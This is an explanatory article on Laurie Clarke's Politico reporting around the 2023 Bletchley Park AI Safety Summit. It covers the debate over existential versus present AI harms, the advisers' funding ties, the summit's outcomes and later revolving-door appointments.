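# Laurie Clarke's reporting on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the summits that followed

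## Who Laurie Clarke is and what Clarke reported before the summit

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first international summit on the subject, and it brought together governments, AI companies and researchers. Laurie Clarke, a technology reporter at Politico Europe, covered British AI policy in the months before the summit. Clarke was the sole author of a September 2023 article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Sunak was then prime minister, and "doomers" is an unfriendly name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

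The headline touched on an existing dispute over whether to focus on existential risk or present harms. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, while present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to that editorial. It argues that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, preferably together, since separate specialisms are inefficient. That principle is hard to fault, but someone still has to choose which risks come first on the agenda of a two-day summit.

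### Earlier work on technology and its rules

Clarke studied psychology at University College London and took a master's degree in media and journalism at Glasgow, according to The Org's *Laurie Clarke*, a profile in an online directory of company staff. Clarke then held staff jobs at the technology publisher IDG (2018 to 2019), WIRED UK (to February 2020) and New Statesman Tech (to December 2021), before freelancing for about a year and a half. Raconteur's *Laurie Clarke*, a contributor page from the freelance years, also mentions work in the *Observer*. Clarke joined Politico Europe in May 2023.

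Clarke's earlier articles often deal with the power of large technology companies and the difficulty of restraining it. Clarke covered the Facebook whistleblower's appeal to the US Congress for the New Statesman. According to that article's summary line, the proposed remedies would make Facebook stronger. *All articles by Laurie Clarke*, the author page at the business technology site Tech Monitor, includes an article on British plans to remove human review from some algorithmic decisions. Older Tech Monitor articles cover the bills that technology giants lobbied on in Washington in 2020 and the ambassadors that governments had begun sending to the industry. In another Tech Monitor article, Clarke asked whether a workers' union could hold Google to account where regulators had failed.

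Two of the Tech Monitor articles are specifically about AI rules. Clarke wrote both after the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021.

The first concerns "soft law", meaning principles, guidelines and standards that set expectations but cannot be directly enforced by governments. In Tech Monitor, Clarke reported on researchers at Arizona State University who had collected 634 examples from 2001 to 2019. About 90% dated from the last three years of that period, and about 70% disclosed no means of enforcement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, one of the researchers, told Clarke that organisations would abandon a programme once enforcing it no longer suited them. Angela Daly, a law academic at Strathclyde, said that companies sometimes use ethics to look busy and so fend off regulation.

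The piece criticises voluntary rules but also reports points in their favour. Public bodies had created more than a third of the programmes in the database. Gutierrez cited research on the United States that found about 88% of the legal gaps opened by AI needed only a clarification or amendment of existing law, and he expected soft law to stay central for some time. Another interviewee, the Tübingen researcher Thilo Hagendorff, complained that ethics guidelines favoured problems with a technical fix and neglected others, such as badly paid data work and job losses.

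The other article followed the lobbying over the AI Act. The Commission's consultation had drawn 304 submissions, and Clarke described what the companies wanted. TechUK, the British industry body, thought the definition of AI was so broad that it took in ordinary statistical software. Huawei and IBM also asked for a narrower one. Small firms complained that the Act relied on technical standards, which are written by committees full of people from large companies because small ones cannot spare the staff. Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the draft "company-centric" and feared the influence of Big Tech's lobbyists. To show the scale of that influence, Clarke cited a count of 271 meetings that Commission officials had held about another digital law, the Digital Services Act, three quarters of them with industry lobbyists. Axel Voss, a German conservative,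 argued the opposite case in Tech Monitor, against banning whole classes of AI such as facial recognition.

Clarke was already interested in who gets to write AI rules about two years before the Bletchley summit. Neither article mentions existential risk, so we can't tell from them what Clarke thought of it. They discuss dangers such as biased decisions, facial recognition and autonomous weapons, which were the usual concerns in the policy debate in 2021.

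### The change of tone in London, March to May 2023

The British government's thinking still had roughly this range in early 2023. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) give the fullest account of how that changed. They are at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group whose members took part in the debate, so their account is partly an insiders' history.

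In March 2023 the government published a white paper setting out a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. Existing regulators would oversee the use of AI in their own fields, and nobody would regulate the technology itself. Ministers thought it "premature" to act on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that underlie products like ChatGPT. Dickson, a Politico reporter who later shared bylines with Clarke, covered the plan on 29 March under the headline "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm". Around the same time, Musk and others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asking for a six-month pause on training any system larger than GPT-4. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, called the white paper "toothless exhortation".

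The government also set up a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Its stated aims at this stage were largely economic. It was meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in the technology and get people using it safely.

On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement afterwards, published as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed together the risks they had discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had never before publicly acknowledged such a threat. According to Ritchie and colleagues, who draw on later Politico reporting, the three executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. On this point, the official statement refers only to "possible avenues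 for international collaboration". In 2018 the Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of using AI.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence declaration calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the same three companies signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, the British pioneer of deep learning, who had just left Google to speak freely.

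### The Politico articles, May to September 2023

Clarke's first known article on the subject for Politico is dated the day after that declaration. Seven relevant headlines, with their dates and bylines, come from Politico's author page for Clarke, as the Wayback Machine archived it on 28 September 2023. A headline gives an article's subject and angle but not its argument or evidence, and editors often write headlines, so a sharp phrase may not be the reporter's own. Other sites confirm parts of the entries for 12 June, 25 August and 14 September. The author page is the only source for the other four, which deserve more caution.

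On 31 May, Clarke and Dickson reported that Sunak and President Biden were to discuss AI. On 5 June, Clarke, Dickson and Gallardo published "Rishi Sunak wants to lead the world on AI. The world ain't listening".

A good deal of commentary at the time agreed with that second headline. The Week's opinion round-up, *Rishi Sunak’s gambit*, reported that Sunak "bristled" when someone asked whether a "midsize country" was right for the job. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, made a diplomatic argument in an article that Inforrm, a media law blog, republished that month. The EU had nearly finished its AI Act, Washington and Brussels had just launched three joint expert groups on AI, and Japan had had a principles-based approach like Britain's since 2019. On this view, Britain had little to offer other countries. Sanchez-Graells also accused the government of neglecting present harms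 such as algorithmic discrimination while it chased "fantasy concerns" about extinction, and claimed that experts were united in putting the extinction risk close to zero. That last claim was wrong, since Hinton and other leading researchers had just signed a statement to the contrary, but the argument about Britain's weak position does not depend on it.

Two days after the 5 June headline, the government announced the summit. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave no venue or date beyond "this autumn". At the summit, countries, companies and researchers would agree measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI", including those from "frontier systems". The press release quoted five company executives in support, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British firm Faculty. It quoted no academics or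 campaigners, and the only other person quoted was the prime minister.

"Frontier AI" became the government's standard term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. One argument for treating these models separately is that they need enormous and fast-growing computing power, so only a few companies can afford to build them, and a government could oversee those companies without regulating everyone else. According to Ritchie and colleagues, critics replied that such rules would concentrate power and direct effort toward speculative dangers.

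In *PM London Tech Week speech*, delivered on 12 June, Sunak (2023) told technology investors and founders that Britain should be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. He also said the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. Politico's story on this is the third on Clarke's list. Slashdot's *OpenAI, DeepMind Will Open Up Models To UK Government* reproduces the story's opening and links to Politico, but gives no byline. The opening stays close to the speech, which suggests the story was a quick news report rather than an investigation.

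The taskforce was changing too. Its new chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had signed the pause letter and had written of the race to build ever more powerful AI, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". Ministers had talked about sovereign capabilities in March, but the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put "vital AI safety research" near the top. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

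On 25 July Clarke and Bristow published a piece on the "revolving door" through which people move between political jobs in Westminster and jobs at Big Tech companies. Of the summer's headlines, this one is closest to Clarke's earlier work on lobbying. It is one of the headlines that no other source confirms, and it is unclear from the subject alone whether the piece dealt specifically with AI policy.

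The headline of a 15 August article by Clarke, Bristow and Volpicelli said that Sunak was running out of time. The worry was reasonable then. Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a note from an American law firm dated five days earlier, reports that the government had only just named two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matthew Clifford, to prepare a summit for November. The summit had no fixed date or guest list, and it was unclear who in government was in charge, what the meeting should produce, or whether civil society groups would have a place. The UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* then settled the place and the days, and ministers repeated both to the House of Commons on 19 September in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The worry about the timetable proved unfounded.

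Akin's note had listed China's participation among the open questions. On 25 August, Clarke, Manancourt and Bristow reported that Britain expected China to attend the summit. *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, on the news-summary site Sumability, has the same story without the bylines and names Japan, the United States and the EU as the reluctant allies.

The next article, the "doomers" piece of 14 September, has the strongest evidence of Clarke's authorship. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, names Clarke as the article's sole author in its reference list, which also gives the article's title, date and web address. The address contains the words "pivot", "safety summit" and "effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Some in the movement treat AI catastrophe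 as a top priority, often because of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. On that view, preventing extinction matters enormously because extinction would keep all later generations from being born.

The philosophy paper questions a leading argument for existential risk, that AI agents with almost any goal would tend to seek power, and argues that the political attention to such risks needs a stronger justification. It cites Clarke only for the statement that Sunak convened the summit to address existential risks from AI. That purpose is narrower than the one in the government's announcement of 7 June, which mentioned the experts' warning that AI could endanger humanity but said the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". The paper does not repeat the more contentious half of the headline, the claim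 that people from Silicon Valley were doing the shaping.

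## The dispute over who set the summit's agenda

In October 2023, shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a non-profit that does journalism about data and democracy, published a detailed investigation of the Frontier AI Taskforce, arguing that outsiders were steering British policy. The investigation concluded that existential risk was on the summit's agenda, in place of immediate harms, because of "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* presents the same investigation and refers readers to the Politico "doomers" story for further concerns about the Alignment Research Center, an organisation the government had brought in to research AI risks. It does not describe those concerns, so the findings below are not Clarke's.

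### The ties and the sums

Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce, co-founded the Alignment Research Center and worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. At the time, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center. The Citizens links to Open Philanthropy's own disclosure of these relationships. Christiano was also a director of Ought, which received $5 million in 2022 from a fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation.

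David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had $2.34 million in funding from four bodies linked to effective altruism: Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million in two grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. Byline Times writes that Krueger "personally received" about this much, but The Citizens calls it only "funding", which for a researcher may mean money to run a laboratory. Krueger had also helped secure a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

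The Citizens describes Matt Clifford, the prime minister's joint representative for the summit, as "deep in Google money", although the only money it lists came from two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Both invested in Entrepreneur First, an investment company that Clifford had co-founded and that raised £130 million in 2022. Hassabis later welcomed the summit in the government's announcement of it. The Citizens lists no effective altruist funding for Clifford.

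Both accounts leave out the clearest financial conflict, which was that Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, owned shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, all within the taskforce's scope. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), Hogarth sold the first three holdings at June 2023 prices to avoid profiting from events after the appointment. Hogarth also gave up any personal gain from Stability AI and agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which Hogarth had an interest. The UK government had mentioned the divestments when it announced the appointment, four months before The Citizens published.

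The published record on Clifford is thinner. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out detailed conditions for Clifford's job as the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, which began in January 2025, but none for the three earlier months as summit representative. It also lists shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired, and a stake in a fund called Plural Platform; Hogarth was a partner at the investment firm Plural. The entries describe Clifford's interests in early 2025, and Clifford may have made some of the investments after the summit.

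The members of this small group shared funders, friends and investments. The Citizens treats these ties as the explanation for the agenda, but it identifies no decision made because of a grant or a friendship. Its profiles end with questions, such as why the government had not chosen researchers with a different outlook. One complaint requires no inference, since the department did not reply when Byline Times asked how its rules on conflicts applied to members other than the chair.

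### The government's defence

Six days after the summit, Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior civil servant for digital technology, defended the agenda before MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Clifford's argument, recorded in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), was mostly about timing. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment. Spending more had so far produced more capable models, but nobody, including the companies, could predict what a new model would be able to do. By default, a very wide range of people would have access to it, perhaps including some who were planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

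Clifford pointed out that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations already discussed other aspects of AI. Mian said similarly that Britain's existing regulators could deal with harms in their own sectors. The Information Commissioner, for instance, had already acted against suspected breaches of data protection law. "The gap has been on the safety side," Mian said. On this account, the government could focus on safety without thinking present harms less important.

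Both witnesses also denied the summit had ignored those harms. Mian said the press had "massively oversold" the split between campaigners concerned with the present and companies concerned with extinction. Clifford described a demonstration at a summit session in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed working class.

The MPs were not satisfied. Greg Clark, the chair, asked about the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, which was voluntary and had produced six reports in more than a year. He added that American officials already planned for their own safety institute to guide regulators on discrimination. Mian thought it "slightly too early" to say whether the British one would. The witnesses also used "safety" somewhat inconsistently. Clifford counted bias as a safety risk when Clark asked about it, but later called this an open question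 and said that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. Mian left what he called "non-safety issues" to the regulators. That division is reasonable if the regulators have the powers and guidance they need, but Clark doubted that they did.

The government could also point to people with no obvious ties to effective altruism. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Geoffrey Hinton had signed the extinction statement. Bengio shared the concern, and The Citizens itself calls Bengio's credentials "unparalleled"; its case against Bengio rests mainly on Google's donations to Mila, about $10 million in all. But many of these ideas about AI risk came from the movement, and a scientist who took none of its money could still have found its arguments convincing. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of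 the people who hold these ideas, Landau-Taylor (2025) describes how the ideas took shape among effective altruists and the related rationalist community before they spread.

### Did the advisers change the policy?

The order of events counts against The Citizens' theory. Sunak acknowledged existential risk on 24 May 2023 and announced the summit on 7 June. Hogarth's appointment began on 12 June, and the advisory board came later. Clifford became the summit representative on 1 August. None of them needed an official post to give advice, and they may well have influenced the detailed agenda, but the taskforce cannot have first brought the subject to Sunak's attention. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are more likely to have done so, since they met Sunak on the day he acknowledged the risk. Hogarth had publicly called for a slower race to build powerful AI, so ministers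 knew his views when they made him chair.

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee published the report of its own inquiry, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the peers found the government too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety" and saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes their call for safeguards in the department against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". "Inadvertent" seems the right word, because advisers who sincerely agree with each other can still do harm by hiring one another, even if nobody has bought a policy.

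Clifford's next government job is some evidence that politicians were choosing the direction of policy. He had worked for a prime minister who wanted a safety summit. After Labour won the July 2024 election, its ministers, who wanted growth, asked him to lead the review for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for drawing economic benefits from the technology.

Labour has since taken up frontier risks too. In September 2026, its AI minister wanted Britain to lead on them, according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026). A written answer that December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), confirmed that the prime minister would put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. This shows that the concern could outlast Sunak's circle, but it is poor evidence about Sunak's motives because AI had become far more capable by then.

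A similar argument was under way in the United States. In October 2023 Politico published "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", an article by a different reporter about policy fellows in Washington with links to Open Philanthropy. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) took it as proof of an entrenched lobby. Effective altruists who discussed the Politico article online disagreed about it. Several complained that the reporter had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders and had ignored its long debates about how likely a catastrophe is. Others thought it fair to ask about Open Philanthropy's connections with AI companies through investments, board seats and marriage. One suggested that the movement's funders might have avoided paying for public campaigns to pause AI because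 they feared losing influence with the companies. That would be a subtler conflict of interest than the one The Citizens alleged, because it would make the movement's policies milder.

Two years later, Müller and Spielkamp took up the American example in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2025). They note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. They say this demonstrates "direct institutional influence channels". It demonstrates access, but to show influence they would need evidence that Heinrich did something differently as a result.

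By then the American right was making the charge too. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had attacked a "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy replied that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of the risks. British critics had accused the doomers of serving Silicon Valley, but Sacks had close ties to Silicon Valley's investors, so the two sets of critics can hardly both be right about whose interests the warnings serve.

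### Later jobs at Anthropic

Sunak's posts as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic became public in October 2025, as Free Malaysia Today's *UK’s ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (2025) reported. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs, had already considered the Anthropic post. In its letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee called Sunak "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit" and acknowledged that people could see some of his policies as good for a company like Anthropic. But Sunak had held no one-to-one meetings with the company as prime minister, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to it. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably regard the job as a reward.

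Sunak told the committee that Anthropic had contacted him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that his pay would go to a charity, the Richmond Project. The committee's conditions barred him from lobbying the British government or starting any contact with it on Anthropic's behalf until two years after he left office. He was still an adviser in June 2026, according to *Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026), and the two-year ban ended the next month.

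Others from the same circle made the same move. Sunak's former senior adviser Liam Booth-Smith joined Anthropic in 2025, according to The National CIO Review's *Ex-UK Prime Minister Takes on Big Tech Advisory Roles*. Clifford followed in September 2026, intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, by then the committee's chair, called this a "clear conflict of interest". Within days Clifford resigned as chair of the agency, agreeing to stay until 6 November.

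The minister told Onwurah that officials had known of the Anthropic job since 31 July and had agreed in August that Clifford could hold both roles, with recusals (McDonald, 2026). After the resignation, the department banned new partnerships between the agency and Anthropic during the handover. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had alleged impropriety by Clifford. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that British start-ups had lost their supposed champion to an American rival, a complaint that has little to do with extinction or effective altruism.

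This is more relevant to the "revolving door" that Clarke and Bristow wrote about in July 2023 than to the origins of the summit. A job that someone takes two or three years later can explain an earlier decision only if that person expected the job when making the decision, and no evidence has emerged that they did in either case.

### Did existential risk crowd out present harms?

Müller and Spielkamp explain how a focus on extinction could crowd out attention to present harms. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, the result will exceed any harm to people alive now. A policymaker who accepts this calculation will always put extinction first. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and agree that work on the two kinds of harm could be complementary, but they think it stops being so when one side relies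 on a calculation that always favors it. They add that the focus on extinction suits AI companies because it leaves their present business models alone.

This is a good argument against a strict form of longtermism, but Clifford's public case for the summit did not depend on longtermism, since a biological attack in 2024 would have been a disaster for people already alive. The argument applies to Britain only if officials or advisers privately ranked the risks as Müller and Spielkamp describe.

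People disagree about whether the two causes compete for the same resources. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the complaint that work on existential risk takes money and attention from present harms, and note that some people on the other side deny any such imbalance. (This Bristow is an independent researcher, not Clarke's colleague at Politico.) They find that the two camps back many of the same policies and both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of the danger.

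British spending gives little support to the crowding-out theory. Ministers had first intended the taskforce's £100 million for building "sovereign capabilities" in AI, so the safety research displaced an industrial project rather than a programme on discrimination. The disclosure standard that Clark asked about dates from 2021, and the white paper of March 2023 did not mention it, two months before Sunak spoke publicly of existential risk. Ministers' preference for light regulation explains this neglect at least as well as crowding-out does.

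Attention is harder to track than money. The Lords committee thought that fears of extinction were distracting policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation. However, DIGIT reported that the committee would not rule out catastrophe and wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. The American executive order of October 2023 dealt with dangerous capabilities and discrimination in one document, so a government could attend to both.

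In February 2025 the British government changed the name of the taskforce's successor from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". According to Fortune (2025), Hogarth insisted that its focus had been on security "from the start". That is hard to reconcile with Clifford's evidence of November 2023, in which he cited the institute's own demonstration of class bias to show that the summit had not left bias out.

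## What the Bletchley Park summit agreed and who was there

Officials negotiated the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main document, before the delegates arrived. Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported on 21 October that a draft already described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and that officials hoped to finish the wording on 25 October. The British government published the declaration as the summit opened on 1 November. It therefore shows what governments would accept in advance, and what they heard at Bletchley had little influence on it.

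### Day one: the declaration

In the declaration, the governments warned that frontier AI could do great damage if people misused it deliberately, or if its developers failed to keep it under control and in line with what humans intend. The governments worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

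They also called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important". But the text's agenda covers only frontier risks. It calls for building a shared scientific understanding of those risks and developing national policies to deal with them, including safety tests and more openness from companies. On present harms, the governments mainly welcomed work already under way in other international bodies. Clifford and Mian defended the same division of labour to MPs a week later.

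The governments made light commitments. They resolved to cooperate, support a research network and meet again in 2024, and accepted that national approaches might differ. They created no regulator, set no mandatory standards for models and agreed no penalties. The text also doesn't address military uses of AI or whether companies should release powerful models openly.

Reports differ on how many governments signed the declaration. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the European Union and 28 countries, including Britain. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, gives 29 countries, presumably by counting the EU as one. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. The guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*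 (2023), names 27 governments besides the host. It includes New Zealand, which was not an original signatory, and omits Chile, which was.

Eight roundtables met that day, four of them on risks. The chairs' notes, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are more candid than the declaration. The misuse group thought GPT-4 and its equivalents made cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons "slightly easier" for unskilled people. Another group discussed sudden jumps in capability. The group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, agreed that current models posed no existential risk but found too little evidence to rule one out in future. It suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development.

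The fourth risk group discussed harm to society, and was the only one of the four to cover present harms. Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported that known frontier AI was already "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed what she thought was a late decision by the organisers to widen the agenda.

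### Day two: model testing and a scientific report

On 2 November Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of governments, which companies, academics and civil society groups joined for a second session. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the terms. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where they safely could. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The statement does not give governments the power to hold back a model that fails.

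Britain also commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with advisers from the participating countries. Gill (2023) writes in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, that the advisory panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The request was modest, but it addressed a real problem, since the roundtables had just shown how little the participants agreed on which risks mattered most.

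Participants raised stronger measures but left them all for the next summits, in South Korea and France. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that voluntary promises would eventually need the force of law, that developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them, and that governments should test models during training.

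### China's presence

Sunak's invitation to China had divided his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", according to the South China Morning Post. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, described China's attendance as still uncertain. Washington had recently tightened controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

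Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended and shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said every nation had a right to develop the technology. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that the remark about nations' rights alluded to the chip controls.

It is less clear whether Wu attended the second day. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. AFP's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) reported that Britain had not invited China to that day's more sensitive discussions. But Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that the Chinese ministry said on Friday that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting,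 and that British officials would not comment. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that China's presence might be inappropriate at some sessions. Although the claim comes from the Chinese side, Wu was probably there for at least part of the day, because Britain could easily have denied it and did not.

China joined the agreement on general principles but not the more practical testing plan, which was among Western governments and their partners. The Chinese ministry declined to explain why. Drexel thought even narrow cooperation between Washington and Beijing would be difficult, because American diplomats found that China put the wider rivalry ahead of shared problems. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, was more hopeful because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms.

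### The guests and the absentees

About 150 representatives took part in the two-day summit. Attendees included the American vice president, Kamala Harris; the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen; and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The technology executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who attended both days. Sunak interviewed Musk in London after the summit closed.

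Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader at Bletchley besides Britain's Rishi Sunak. President Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and Canada's Justin Trudeau sent his industry minister. Germany and France sent ministers in place of Olaf Scholz and Emmanuel Macron.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that Sunak had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, called the summit a "closed door event" and wanted it to address harms such as dismissal by algorithm and unfair profiling of loan applicants.

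The guest list partly supports them. It contains 46 academic and civil society bodies but no trade union. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). But AI Now and Mozilla, which both signed the letter, were on the list, as was the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. An invitation did not guarantee influence, though. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told TIME that most important decisions were opaque "even though we are in the room" (*U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, But Meaningful, Progress*).

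The governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, among others, took part, but few civil society groups from the Global South did. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, partly blame the short notice, because non-governmental guests learned of their places a month or less before the event and a British visa took three weeks on average.

### Two safety institutes and a June headline

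A week before the summit, Sunak announced that Britain would have the world's first AI Safety Institute. It was a permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first job was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

Raimondo then told the summit's delegates on 1 November that the US would have its own AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate frontier models and form a partnership with the British one, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. The American institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The same day, Harris gave a speech on American AI policy elsewhere in London. Two days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of potentially dangerous models to share their safety test results with the government.

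Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the United States "definitely cut across the summit". A British official replied that Washington had given months of notice and that the two governments had planned the timing together. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, could not see how anyone had lost, since the institutes were going to collaborate. Menon and the official may both be right, since Britain could have agreed to the announcement and still lost some of the attention it wanted.

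No article by Clarke from the days of the summit has come to light, but the summit is a fair test of the June headline on her article with Dickson and Gallardo, which said the world was not listening to Sunak. Several facts support it. Most G7 leaders stayed at home. According to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK*, Sunak hoped in June for a global AI watchdog in London, but the summit created no such body. Africanews (2023) reported that Britain had scaled back such ideas because other countries showed little enthusiasm. Britain also had little economic strength to support its bid, since its AI industry had attracted less than a tenth as much investment as America's in 2022.

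Contrary to the headline, 27 other countries, including the United States and China, accepted a British text. South Korea and France agreed to hold further summits. By October 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was calling the British institute a "blueprint". Other governments would not let Britain regulate AI for them, but they listened to its proposals about testing and research, which required much less of them.

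### What access the companies gave

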